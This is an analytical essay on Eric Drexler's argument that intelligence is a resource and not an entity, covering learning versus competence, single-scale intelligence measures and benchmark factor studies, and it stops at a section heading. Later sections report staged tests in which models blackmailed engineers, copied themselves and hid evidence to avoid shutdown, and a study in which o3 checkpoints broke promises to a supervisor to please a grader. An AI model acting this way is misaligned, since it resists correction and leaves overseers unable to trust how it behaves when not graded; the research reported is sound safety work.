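# Eric Drexler's essay "Why intelligence isn't a thing"

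## What the essay says and where its argument came from

*Why intelligence isn't a thing* is an essay of about 600 words that Eric Drexler published in early 2024 in his newsletter, AI Prospects. He argues that the word "intelligence" covers two separate properties, learning and doing, and that AI is a resource for people to use and need not be a being with a will of its own.

Drexler is best known as a pioneer of nanotechnology. Effective Altruism's short profile, *Eric Drexler*, traces this reputation to a 1981 paper and the 1992 book *Nanosystems*. According to the newsletter's biography, *About the Author*, he is now a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe and previously held the same title at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects.

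AI Prospects deals largely with strategy, including arms races, verification between rival states, secure software, and how conflict changes when resources grow enormously. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, the issue of 31 March 2024, Drexler (2024) described the project as an argument that AI has opened less risky paths to attractive outcomes for the world. The essay on intelligence supplies a premise for that project. Planning how to use AI makes little sense if AI is going to make the plans, so Drexler first has to persuade readers that AI is something people can use.

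The essay dates from the first half of 2024, probably from the first few months. Drexler cites a January 2024 paper as a recent example. The blogger Scott Alexander announced Drexler's *AI Prospects* as a new blog in *Links For February 2024* (2024). The essay is not among the issues of *AI Prospects* that run from late June 2024 to June 2025, so it must be older than those.

### The idea it opposes

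In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI itself drives very rapid AI progress.

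In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) paraphrased the shared idea slightly more strictly as "a system able to outperform any person in any task whatsoever".

Both definitions describe a single intellect that outperforms a person at everything, or nearly everything. This makes it natural to worry about the machine as one would about a person. Good already wondered whether it would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

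### The argument in steps

Drexler's reply runs through six steps, though he does not number them.

1. Learning and doing are different properties. People call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do. Either can exist without the other. A child may have few skills and learn quickly, while an expert with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, may keep great expertise and learn nothing. (From here on, "learning capacity" means how readily a system gains new abilities, and "competence" means what it can do now, which Drexler calls "doing".)
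2. AI development separates the two. Developers typically train a model, test it and only then deploy it. What they deploy can be a frozen model, one whose internal parameters do not change while it is in use. In a healthy person, by contrast, action and learning always go together.
3. Intelligence is a capacity and not a being. It is a property that intelligent systems have, and a resource for solving problems.
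4. Present AI consists of many models. Some solve mathematical problems, some design protein molecules, and large language models handle tasks that involve writing text. One model can delegate to another. Engineers can join a vision model to a vehicle controller and a language model, run millions of copies, and update each model with data from everywhere. Drexler calls the whole a pool of resources.
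5. Nothing shows these models merging into one entity, that is, a single, lasting individual that learns, decides and acts as one, as a person does.
6. Even AI at a superintelligent level can therefore take the form of a pool that people manage, and the key question is what people should do with AI, "not what 'it' will do with us".

Drexler attributes the opposing view to ingrained anthropomorphism. He thinks a vast literature on AI safety assumes that developers will deploy advanced AI as self-modifying entities, because the only high intelligence anyone has encountered comes in that form. Anthropomorphism may well explain the assumption, but that isn't evidence that the assumption is wrong. Drexler also dismisses the mystery around self-improvement in two sentences, saying that AI research is a set of tasks and that AI performs more and more of them.

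The example of the amnesiac expert makes the distinction between learning and doing hard to deny. The statement that intelligence is not a being is also true, but somewhat trivially, since the same holds for every capacity, including strength. The open question is whether very intelligent *systems* will be beings of some sort, and Drexler's argument about that depends on his description of real AI.

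That description fits the examples he chose. The two mathematical ones are AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, and FunSearch, which searches for new mathematical results by writing programs. Both come from Google DeepMind, and both pair a language model that makes proposals with a conventional program that works out or tests the consequences. Neither looks much like a person. But the examples date from the winter of 2023–24, and Drexler draws a conclusion from them about AI at a superintelligent level. When he writes "I see no sign", he fairly reports what he saw at the time, but that observation doesn't explain why the signs should stay absent.

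The word "can" in the last step also matters, because if superintelligent-level AI can take the form of a manageable pool, it can presumably take other forms too, and somebody may build those. Drexler grants in his final footnote that powerful AI agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) are possible and will pose challenges for security. He adds that their value is "surprisingly small", because other ways to organize intelligence are equally capable and easier to handle.

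The essay's conclusion depends on the premise in that footnote, that agents add little. If agents were far more useful than the alternatives, companies and armies would build them, and people would have good reason to ask what "it" will do with us, however separable learning and doing might be. To support the premise, Drexler only points to his earlier piece, "The Open Agency Model" (2023), and promises to return to the subject.

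*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic reader's guide from 2026, gives a gentler reading. It says he wants readers to notice options they had overlooked, and that his writing is not quite a prediction of how people will build AI, nor quite a prescription. For that purpose "can" is enough, since an option only has to exist. This is a fair description of the essay's spirit, but it makes the closing line weaker than it sounds, because showing that a manageable form of AI is available does not show that the other question has stopped mattering.

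The essay challenges the view that one number can rank all systems by intelligence, but only by implication. If "intelligence" covers two separable properties, one system can be ahead of another on the first property and behind it on the second, and nobody can say which is more intelligent without first deciding how much each property counts. Drexler does not draw that conclusion. The word "scalar" never occurs in the essay, and he writes of "superintelligent-level AI", which assumes that there is some level to reach.

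### The 2019 report

Very little of this was new in 2024. In the London talk, Drexler recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, which took him almost three decades. The talk already used the child and the expert, and explicitly criticized Good's and Bostrom's definitions. Instead of amnesia, it used a thought experiment in which one could in principle switch off learning in an expert's brain and still have an expert.

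Drexler (2019) published the written version a year later in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute. It set out a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text or steering a car, normally within limits on time and resources. Complex services use simpler ones, as ordinary software does. As developers automate more tasks, the range of services grows towards everything that people might want done.

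The model is general because one of its services is the development of new services. Without that, even a long list of services would not amount to general intelligence. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, development services propose a design, then build, test and deliver it. For Drexler, general intelligence is this open-ended ability to produce new capabilities, and no single system has to possess them all. Agents are products in this model, and a self-driving car may well be one, but they are not the source of progress.

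Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system that knew a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology would translate better than one that did not, so there is reason to give it superhuman knowledge. Yet it would still be a function that takes in text in one language and returns text in another, with no goal beyond the sentence or book it was translating.

Most of the essay comes from three sections of the report. Section 2 contrasts the intelligent child with the intelligent expert in nearly the same words, and in its title Drexler charges the standard definitions with conflating learning and competence. This is not quite fair to Good, whose sentence is only about competence. People conflate the two later, when they imagine a machine with superhuman competence and assume it will keep learning, and so changing, as it acts. Drexler does call the conflation implicit, and he explains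 that it matters for control because a system that must learn in order to act has to be changeable, and so may be unstable. If competence does not require continued learning, each released version can be fixed software.

The title phrase comes from section 3 of Drexler's 2019 report, where he writes that the general capacity to develop services is "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". In the 2024 essay, he applies the same idea to the entire state of the art in AI, which is a larger claim but easier to illustrate with products that already existed.

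The complaint about anthropomorphism comes from Section 5, which makes the point more carefully. Bostrom had warned against picturing AI as human, because human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler answers that minds themselves form a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. He argues that researchers who model AI as a rational agent remove human values and human limits but keep a "mind-shaped" slot, the role that a mind plays in guiding an organism's decisions.

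In the same section he concedes, as the essay does not, that others have argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a state towards which AI systems may drift whether or not anyone intends it. How large a share of possible systems would drift that way remains open, but he thinks it is far from all of them. This is a better form of the argument than "I see no sign", because an opponent can see what they would need to show, which is that the pull towards a single mind-like system extends to the systems people will actually build.

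The essay also condenses or omits other parts of the report. One section of the report argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value, a premise the essay leaves to a footnote. Another covers the "ample risks" of the AI services model, including that services could empower bad actors, supply addictive products, or help someone build the dangerous agents that the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who knows only the essay, which describes real AI systems as "more stable and easier to manage" than those of folklore, will get a more optimistic picture than Drexler's own.

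### Later uses

Drexler builds on the essay in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), an article published on 21 November 2025. In its first footnote, he cites the essay in arguing against definitions of intelligence that require both learning capacity and competence, which he says would wrongly exclude human infants and frozen models. He had used the distinction between learning and competence in 2024 to expose a confusion about what advanced AI would be like, and now uses it to keep the definition of intelligence wide enough to include existing models. He then sets the debate over definitions aside, saying that the questions that matter arise at the high end of "the intelligence spectrum", a phrase that seems at odds with the essay's title.

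Drexler reuses the essay most fully in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which combined twenty-seven articles in early 2026, two years after the series began. It opens with the sentence "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". At least one commenter on the copy of the guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* posted to the forum LessWrong found that sentence unintelligible. *Framework* also reuses the child and the adult, the pool of resources, and the closing question about what "we should do with AI". Drexler discloses that Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarized the conceptual core of the series, and that he steered the drafts and edited the result, so some of the phrasing may be Claude's condensation of his.

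Between 2024 and 2026, Drexler moved the possibility of unified, goal-pursuing AI from the last footnote into the main text of *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that "such entities may be developed". He now says that the classic warnings about them are often correct under the conditions they assume. His case rests on the claim that those conditions depend on design choices and the structure of tasks, and don't follow from high capability itself.

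## Learning, doing and the idea of a single scale of intelligence

Drexler supports the distinction between learning and doing with the examples of a child, an expert and an expert with amnesia. Only the last shows that someone can perform well without learning. The child and the healthy expert both keep learning whenever they act, so they show only that people use the word "intelligence" for both abilities.

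In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler writes that such an adult may "learn nothing", which is slightly too strong. Henry Molaison, whom psychologists studied for decades as H.M., could not remember ever practising mirror drawing, yet his drawing improved from one day to the next. He could also follow a conversation while it lasted. Human learning evidently involves several mechanisms, and an injury can stop one and spare the others. Language models have a version of Molaison's condition.

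In his 2019 report, Drexler sets humans and AI systems side by side in four rows:

| | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and learning | Unified | Separable |
| Nature of experience | Individual, one event after another | Pooled, many events in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Inherent | Optional |
| Knowledge transfer | Instruction and study | Download |

Drexler uses reinforcement learning as his technical example for the claim that performance and learning are separable. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts an agent according to the rewards it earns. Once training is over, the agent performs just as well when rewards are no longer computed.

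The entry on downloads is true of copies of a model but not of knowledge in general. A developer can put the same model on a million machines, but cannot directly transfer just its knowledge of chemistry to a model of a different design. That usually takes further training, which is rather like instruction and study.

### From one version to the next

The usual cycle for a frozen model runs as follows.

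1. Developers choose a network design and gather data. The new model is a large set of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.
2. A training program feeds it examples, measures the error in its outputs, and nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times.
3. Developers stop the adjustments and test the model on tasks that were not in the training data. If the results are poor, they go back to training.
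4. They copy the fixed parameters to many machines. Each copy works without changing any of them.
5. Records of that work flow back to the developers, who filter them and add them to the data for the next version. That version goes through the same training and testing before it replaces the old one.

So the copies' experience does produce learning, but elsewhere and later. In the 2019 report, Drexler works out the advantage for self-driving cars. If N cars pool what they record, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. A thousand cars collect in a day what would take a single car almost three years. Pooling also makes errors rarer. If developers correct a fault after one car has met it and before any other does, each car's chance of being the one that met it is 1/N. Drexler concludes that cars learning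 only from their own driving could not compete.

The figure for errors is a best case, since it assumes that somebody notices the fault, corrects it quickly and introduces no new one. Cars running the same version also share any flaw that the tests missed.

### Systems that learn while in use

Language models complicate this cycle. If a user includes a few examples of an invented notation in the prompt, the text given to the model, it will often use the notation correctly for the rest of the conversation, even though its parameters haven't changed. The examples affect what the model writes because they are part of the input from which it computes each new word. When the conversation ends, the model loses the notation, much as H.M. forgot a conversation soon after it finished.

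Learning within a prompt blurs the separation between learning and doing but does not remove it. A frozen model can learn for a while, in the ordinary sense of the word, but its ability to do so is fixed, and developers can measure it before release. Drexler allowed for this in 2019 when he wrote that the ability to learn is a capability like any other.

Stored memory further blurs the line between learning and doing. By 2025 several chat assistants, including ChatGPT, could save facts from earlier conversations and insert them into later prompts. The parameters stay frozen, but the model and its saved notes together can get better at a job from week to week, and two initially identical copies can come to behave differently. Users can usually read or delete these notes, unlike a person's memories. Drexler values frozen software largely because the system that runs is the one developers tested.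 But nobody has tested the model with a year of notes about one company's business, so stored memory weakens that safety benefit even though the parameters don't change.

Some deployed systems update their parameters from use. Large recommendation systems have long retrained on fresh clicks, sometimes within minutes. In 2025 the coding company Cursor used a similar method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained Tab on which suggestions people accepted and released new versions very frequently. Yet these systems learn centrally from pooled experience, and the working copies download the result, as in Drexler's table. They shorten the cycle, but learning stays separate from doing as long as each new version is tested before release.

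Learning and doing would no longer be separate if a copy of a model changed its own parameters as it worked and kept the changes. Around the start of 2025, Google researchers published a design called Titans, in which part of the network adjusts its own parameters while it reads a long text, so the model is not fixed even during a single task. The main chat products of 2025 did not work this way. Developers disclose too little about how they run their models for outsiders to be sure about every product of 2026.

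Developers therefore choose whether to separate learning from doing, and they may have reason not to, because an assistant that learns on the job is worth more than one that doesn't. In his 2025 article, Drexler himself expects lasting models of the world and cumulative skills to become valuable as AI takes on more complex work. He again prefers to supply them through pooled learning, in which many copies share one set of updates.

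### Ranking two systems by one number

Suppose that system A can do 90 out of 100 tasks and learns nothing. System B can do only 20, but gains ten more each week, so it matches A in week 7 and can do all 100 in week 8. Giving each system a single score requires weighing present ability against future ability.

Let *w* be the weight on what a system can do today, and 1 − *w* the weight on what it will be able to do in ten weeks. A scores 90 whatever *w* is. B scores 20*w* + 100(1 − *w*), or 100 − 80*w*, which is more than 90 only when *w* is less than one eighth. A firm with a deadline this month will want a large *w* and an investor will want a small one, so they can rank A and B differently even if they agree on every fact about the two systems.

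The clearest attempt at a single number ran into the same difficulty. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points against 90. After 1,000 it is ahead, by 936 to 900. They grant that the better agent depends on how we value near and distant reward. They want one definition, though, and not a family of definitions with an adjustable setting, so they look for a way to remove the choice. Their measure is

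$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, produces an observation and a reward after each action, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K* is the complexity of μ, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

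Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards scores higher. The measure therefore heavily favours learning, and an expert with amnesia would presumably do badly in every environment whose rules take time to discover.

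Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. The weights are harder to justify. Limiting the total reward makes the preference between early and late reward part of each environment. The formula then gives simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Someone who cares about medicine or law has no obvious reason to accept a ranking dominated by very short programs.

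In 2025 Drexler objected that all definitions of intelligence solely as the ability to achieve goals are too narrow, because writing insightful answers to prompts is surely intelligent behaviour. This is not a strong objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, because they put the goal in the environment, which supplies the reward, and their agent can be any rule. A model that answers prompts would get a score in every environment that rewards good answers, whether or not it has goals of its own. The weighting problem, which follows from Drexler's own distinction, is a stronger objection.

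In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) independently use the distinction to sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether they require a system to learn tasks or do them immediately. They favor learning because speed of adaptation can be measured. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible, arguing that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each. This argument overlooks the definition's weights, which let an agent concentrate on the simple environments that count most.

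### Task space

In section 39 of the 2019 report, Drexler replaces the scale with a space of many dimensions, where each task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. An AI service covers a region of this space, as a tile covers part of a floor. A broader service is a larger tile, and a gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has built yet. A service that develops other services on request is a very large tile, though it responds slowly the first time and needs a fuller description of the job.

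Drexler also suggests that engineers could use the picture to build systems. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar items. If engineers represented tasks and services the same way, software could send each new task to the nearest service. Drexler treats this as a separate and stronger proposal, and thinks the picture would be worth having even if another way of matching tasks to services worked better.

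If each system's abilities are a region in a space of tasks, systems can't all be ranked in a single order. One system clearly outranks another only if it does at least as well on every task, and in many pairs neither system does. Measuring the total area each system covers would produce a number, but someone would first have to decide how much area to give each kind of task.

However, showing that no single scale of intelligence exists would not rule out superintelligence as Good and Bostrom defined it, because neither definition needs a scale. A machine that outperforms people at everything ranks above them under any weighting of abilities, and one that outperforms them at nearly everything ranks above them under most.

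### The case against linear models

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue directly against the single-scale view, without building on Drexler. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Since no list of them is definitive and no set of weights is correct, any overall score is arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible might give a very different number.

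Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the yardstick doesn't help, because people keep changing the standard once machines meet it, and because it favours whatever our species does well. We don't count it against people, for example, that they can't navigate by echolocation. The two expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman feats with errors few humans would make. It follows that one absurd mistake and a high IQ score are both weak evidence about a system's general ability.

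Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss psychologists' distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. This is close to the distinction between competence and learning capacity, although reasoning through a new problem is not quite the same as gaining a lasting ability. They hold that nobody can weigh crystallized and fluid intelligence against each other without making an arbitrary choice, and the same difficulty arises in comparing systems A and B.

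They concede that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons still hold. They also argue that a single score loses much information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human skills correlate poorly. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes research showing that scores on different mental tests are overwhelmingly positively correlated, and that one component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people.

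### What benchmark scores show

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test problems), then find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If that one sum accounts for most of the variation, models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on the others.

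The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model rises by doing better on harder tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late 2025 analysis of the data behind an earlier version with 39 benchmarks, reports that the first component captures about half of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer gets 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. The share depends a good deal on the number and variety of tests, and Epoch AI's result, from the most varied set, is close to the figure for humans.

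Comparing models from different years inflates these numbers. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will seem to agree more when their results span many years. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks had turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialization hidden beneath general ability, but the subtraction itself produces much of the effect. When five tests contribute about equally to the common factor, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that must sum to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. His finding that the common factor weakened among models released after September 2024 is based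 on four models.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a single factor is enough to explain models' benchmark results. It used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, and compared several factor structures by how well they predicted answers held out from the analysis. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single general factor scored 0.90, and a general factor plus a specific one for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors predicted just as well as the latter but gave the worst account of the correlations between benchmarks. Many of the entries are variants of a few original models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size implies. The results still suggest a strong common factor, along with real variation that it doesn't explain.

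Epoch AI offers two explanations for that common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models cluster at the agent end, apparently because Anthropic chose to work on agentic ability.

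Even a much stronger common factor would not refute Drexler. Benchmarks mostly measure competence, meaning what a model can do when tested, and the model is usually frozen. High correlations among many kinds of competence don't show whether competence can exist without learning. To test his distinction, a study would also have to measure how quickly each system acquires new abilities. Even if the fastest learners were also the most competent systems, learning and competence would still be separable, as height and weight are.

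The evidence counts against the stronger claim that no useful scale exists. When tests agree this closely, most reasonable weightings rank the models in nearly the same order, so the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to matters much less in practice. This holds for the systems in the tables, which are nearly all general-purpose language models. A program that designs proteins would fit the scale badly, and so would people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern.

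The breadth of these models fits less well with Drexler's picture of task space. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one network design proved best for Go, face recognition and translation, and he expected broad ability to come mainly from combining narrower systems. Specialized models still exist, but Epoch AI describes the field as now dominated by models that at least try to "do it all". In Drexler's terms, these models are very large tiles. His picture allows for such tiles but gives no reason to expect so few of them to cover so much of task space.

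## Whether AI is an entity, and whether it has goals

Drexler's phrase "a resource, not an entity" contains two claims. The conceptual claim is that intelligence is a capacity, and a capacity is not a being. The empirical claim is that existing AI systems are not merging into a single being. The empirical claim could become false as early as next year, but no new kind of AI could refute the conceptual one.

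### A capacity is not a being

In the discussion of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, the LessWrong commenter who found this phrase unintelligible in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* called it "Ryle-inspired pseudo-philosophy". The commenter did not see why anyone needed a warning against confusing the two terms, or how the phrase supported Drexler's next claim, that superintelligent AI does not have to consist of agents. Both complaints also apply to *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, which contains the same phrase.

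The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term "category mistake" famous in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. To make a category mistake is to treat something of one logical type as if it belonged to another. In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is. The visitor expects another building, but the University is the way those places are organized. Ryle thought Descartes had made the same mistake by treating the mind as a second thing hidden inside the body. In Ryle's view, calling people intelligent describes how they do things rather than an inner cause.

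The comparison with Ryle is apt and gives Drexler a decent answer to the first complaint. Someone who looks at a chat model, a protein designer and a vehicle controller and then asks what "the AI" wants may be making the Oxford visitor's mistake. People do talk this way, so a warning is reasonable.

The complaint about agents is harder to answer. Ryle never denied that there are intelligent people. Likewise, intelligence can be a capacity while some systems that have it are beings with plans of their own. The Oxford example also creates a difficulty for Drexler. The University is not an extra building, but it can own land, sign contracts and expel students because its parts are organized well enough to act as one. So even if AI is only many models, we still have to find out how they are organized and whether they act together. The conceptual claim removes one bad reason for expecting a single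 being, but it isn't enough to support the argument by itself.

### How many AIs there are

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, asked how well the 2019 report had held up after the arrival of general models such as GPT-4. He had understood the report to describe developers training a separate model from scratch for each task, beginning with the cheapest, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Foundation models made that picture implausible, because developers train these large models once on very broad data and then adapt them to particular jobs with much less further training.

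Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion by the first method and $1.009 trillion by the second. Automation could therefore reach many tasks at once, and only a few firms could afford to supply the models. Barnett still expected some specialization, because general models cost more to run and a translation service does not need to be as broadly capable as a chief executive.

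Drexler conceded much of this in 2023. He wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. They put broad abilities into a single system, which he said "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that general agents would be too complex.

It is less clear whether general models also undermine the claim about entities. Barnett thought they did not, and credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. A commenter on Barnett's post called this false, arguing that all copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and roughly the same values, with no factions among them, so there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters. The commenter added that people who had warned of "the AI" taking over had always meant many well-coordinated copies. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a "bounded service",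 that its values varied with the prompt, and that nobody had yet observed copies coordinating with each other.

Barnett and the commenter were arguing about different things, sameness and coordination. Systems can be identical without acting as one, as two pocket calculators of the same model show. Barnett had the stronger argument in 2023 on the narrow question of whether AI systems had merged into a single being.

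Sameness matters for a different reason. Copies of one model share its faults, as self-driving cars running the same software version do. Another commenter imagined an AI-run army in which a fault leads the AI to stage a coup. Using several different models would give some protection, but only if their faults were unrelated, and models built from the same foundation model may well share faults. A pool of resources can therefore fail all at once even if it isn't a single entity.

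Assistants that keep memories also make it harder to say that AI contains no entities. One that works for the same person for years, and acts through that person's accounts, lasts and accumulates experience much as an individual does. Drexler argued in 2025 that such a system can retain knowledge and skill without a "self" that has any drive to survive. Even if he is wrong, a million such assistants would be a million entities working for a million people. They would show that AI contains entities, but not that it is becoming a single one.

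### Intelligence without goals

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the November 2025 article, Drexler defends a different claim, that intelligence does not imply goals. It is easy to confuse this with the essay's claim about entities, because both reject the picture of AI as a person. Four cases show that the number of systems and the presence of goals can vary separately:

| | No goal beyond the task at hand | A lasting goal |
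|---|---|---|
| One system | A frozen model that answers questions | An agent that works to maximize a company's profits |
| Many systems | A translator, a chess program and a protein designer with no links between them | A thousand agents that all try to corner the same market |

The thousand market agents are the difficult case for the essay. Even if Drexler is right that AI is not one entity, people would still need to ask what these agents will do. Whether AI is an entity and whether it has goals are not quite independent questions, since an entity that decides and acts as one presumably has aims of some sort. But systems can have aims without forming a single entity.

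Drexler's argument about goals begins by contrasting evolution with AI training. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and those that fail to preserve themselves leave no descendants, so all animal abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training acts on a model's parameters and keeps changes that improve its performance on tasks, whether or not they would help the model survive. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs and cattle for traits people want, often at the expense of traits the animals would need in the wild. He expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, applying their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

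In a well-known argument, Bostrom observed that survival and resources help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would have reason to seek both. Drexler replies that this applies only to systems that pursue final goals.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites Drexler and blames part of the confusion on the word "goal". People use it both for the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, and for the narrow targets they program into machines. He says a language model will sit idle forever unless someone asks it something.

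John Clark disagreed on the Extropolis mailing list the day after Drexler's article appeared. He was surprised that Drexler still made the argument when AIs had already used blackmail to avoid shutdown, copied themselves to other servers and tried to hide the evidence. He thought such behaviour was to be expected because an intelligent system knows that it can achieve nothing while it is off.

The best-known cases of this kind came from staged tests in which researchers threatened a model with replacement and gave it a way to prevent that. They are still evidence against a flat statement that AI systems don't want anything. But they don't count against the essay's claim about entities, because a model that blackmails an engineer in one test has not merged with any other model.

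Drexler had partly anticipated the objection in a footnote, where he separates foundational drives from contingent agency. A foundational drive organizes everything a system does, as survival and reproduction do in animals. Contingent agency is goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour that results from particular conditions. He lists four possible sources:

- reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with an environment
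- imitation of the goal-directed people in its training data
- designs that maintain goals over time
- economic pressure on AI systems and the companies that run them

He thinks the distinction matters because developers and governments can change these conditions, whereas foundational drives would be inherent and harder to counter.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the guide to reading Drexler, thinks most dismissals misread him, perhaps by reducing his claims to simpler ones that fit the critic's existing picture. This seems true of Clark, who objects to the claim in the title, even though Drexler grants in the footnote that models can behave as Clark describes. But Drexler did choose the title, and it's still unclear how reassuring the footnote is, because a contingent cause can also be common. If developers use reinforcement learning on nearly every leading model, one of Drexler's four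 conditions is almost always present.

### A goal that nobody chose

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined what reinforcement learning does to a model's aims. During this training, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

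The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them as follows.

1. They wrote two sets of fictitious documents. One described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other swapped the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
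4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They applied this to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

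A similar trend appeared even with trivial preferences, such as the style of quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

These versions of o3 were not the product that OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But the result is hard to reconcile with Boudry's view that AI systems want nothing "beyond what has been programmed into them", because OpenAI did not set out to build a model that put the grader ahead of the company. The result fits Drexler's list of sources of contingent agency, which begins with reinforcement learning. It also fits his warning that selection favours systems that are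 good at pleasing people, which may differ from serving them. Højmark and colleagues do not claim that the model values reward for its own sake, and their measure would give the same result for a model that sought the grader's approval to protect some other aim.

The finding counts more heavily against the claim that AI will be manageable. In the essay, Drexler relies on models being trained, tested and then deployed. If a model behaves well because it thinks the test rewards good behaviour, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will act when it thinks nobody is grading it. Dividing the work among many such models would not help much if they all had the same tendency.

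### Owners who want an agent

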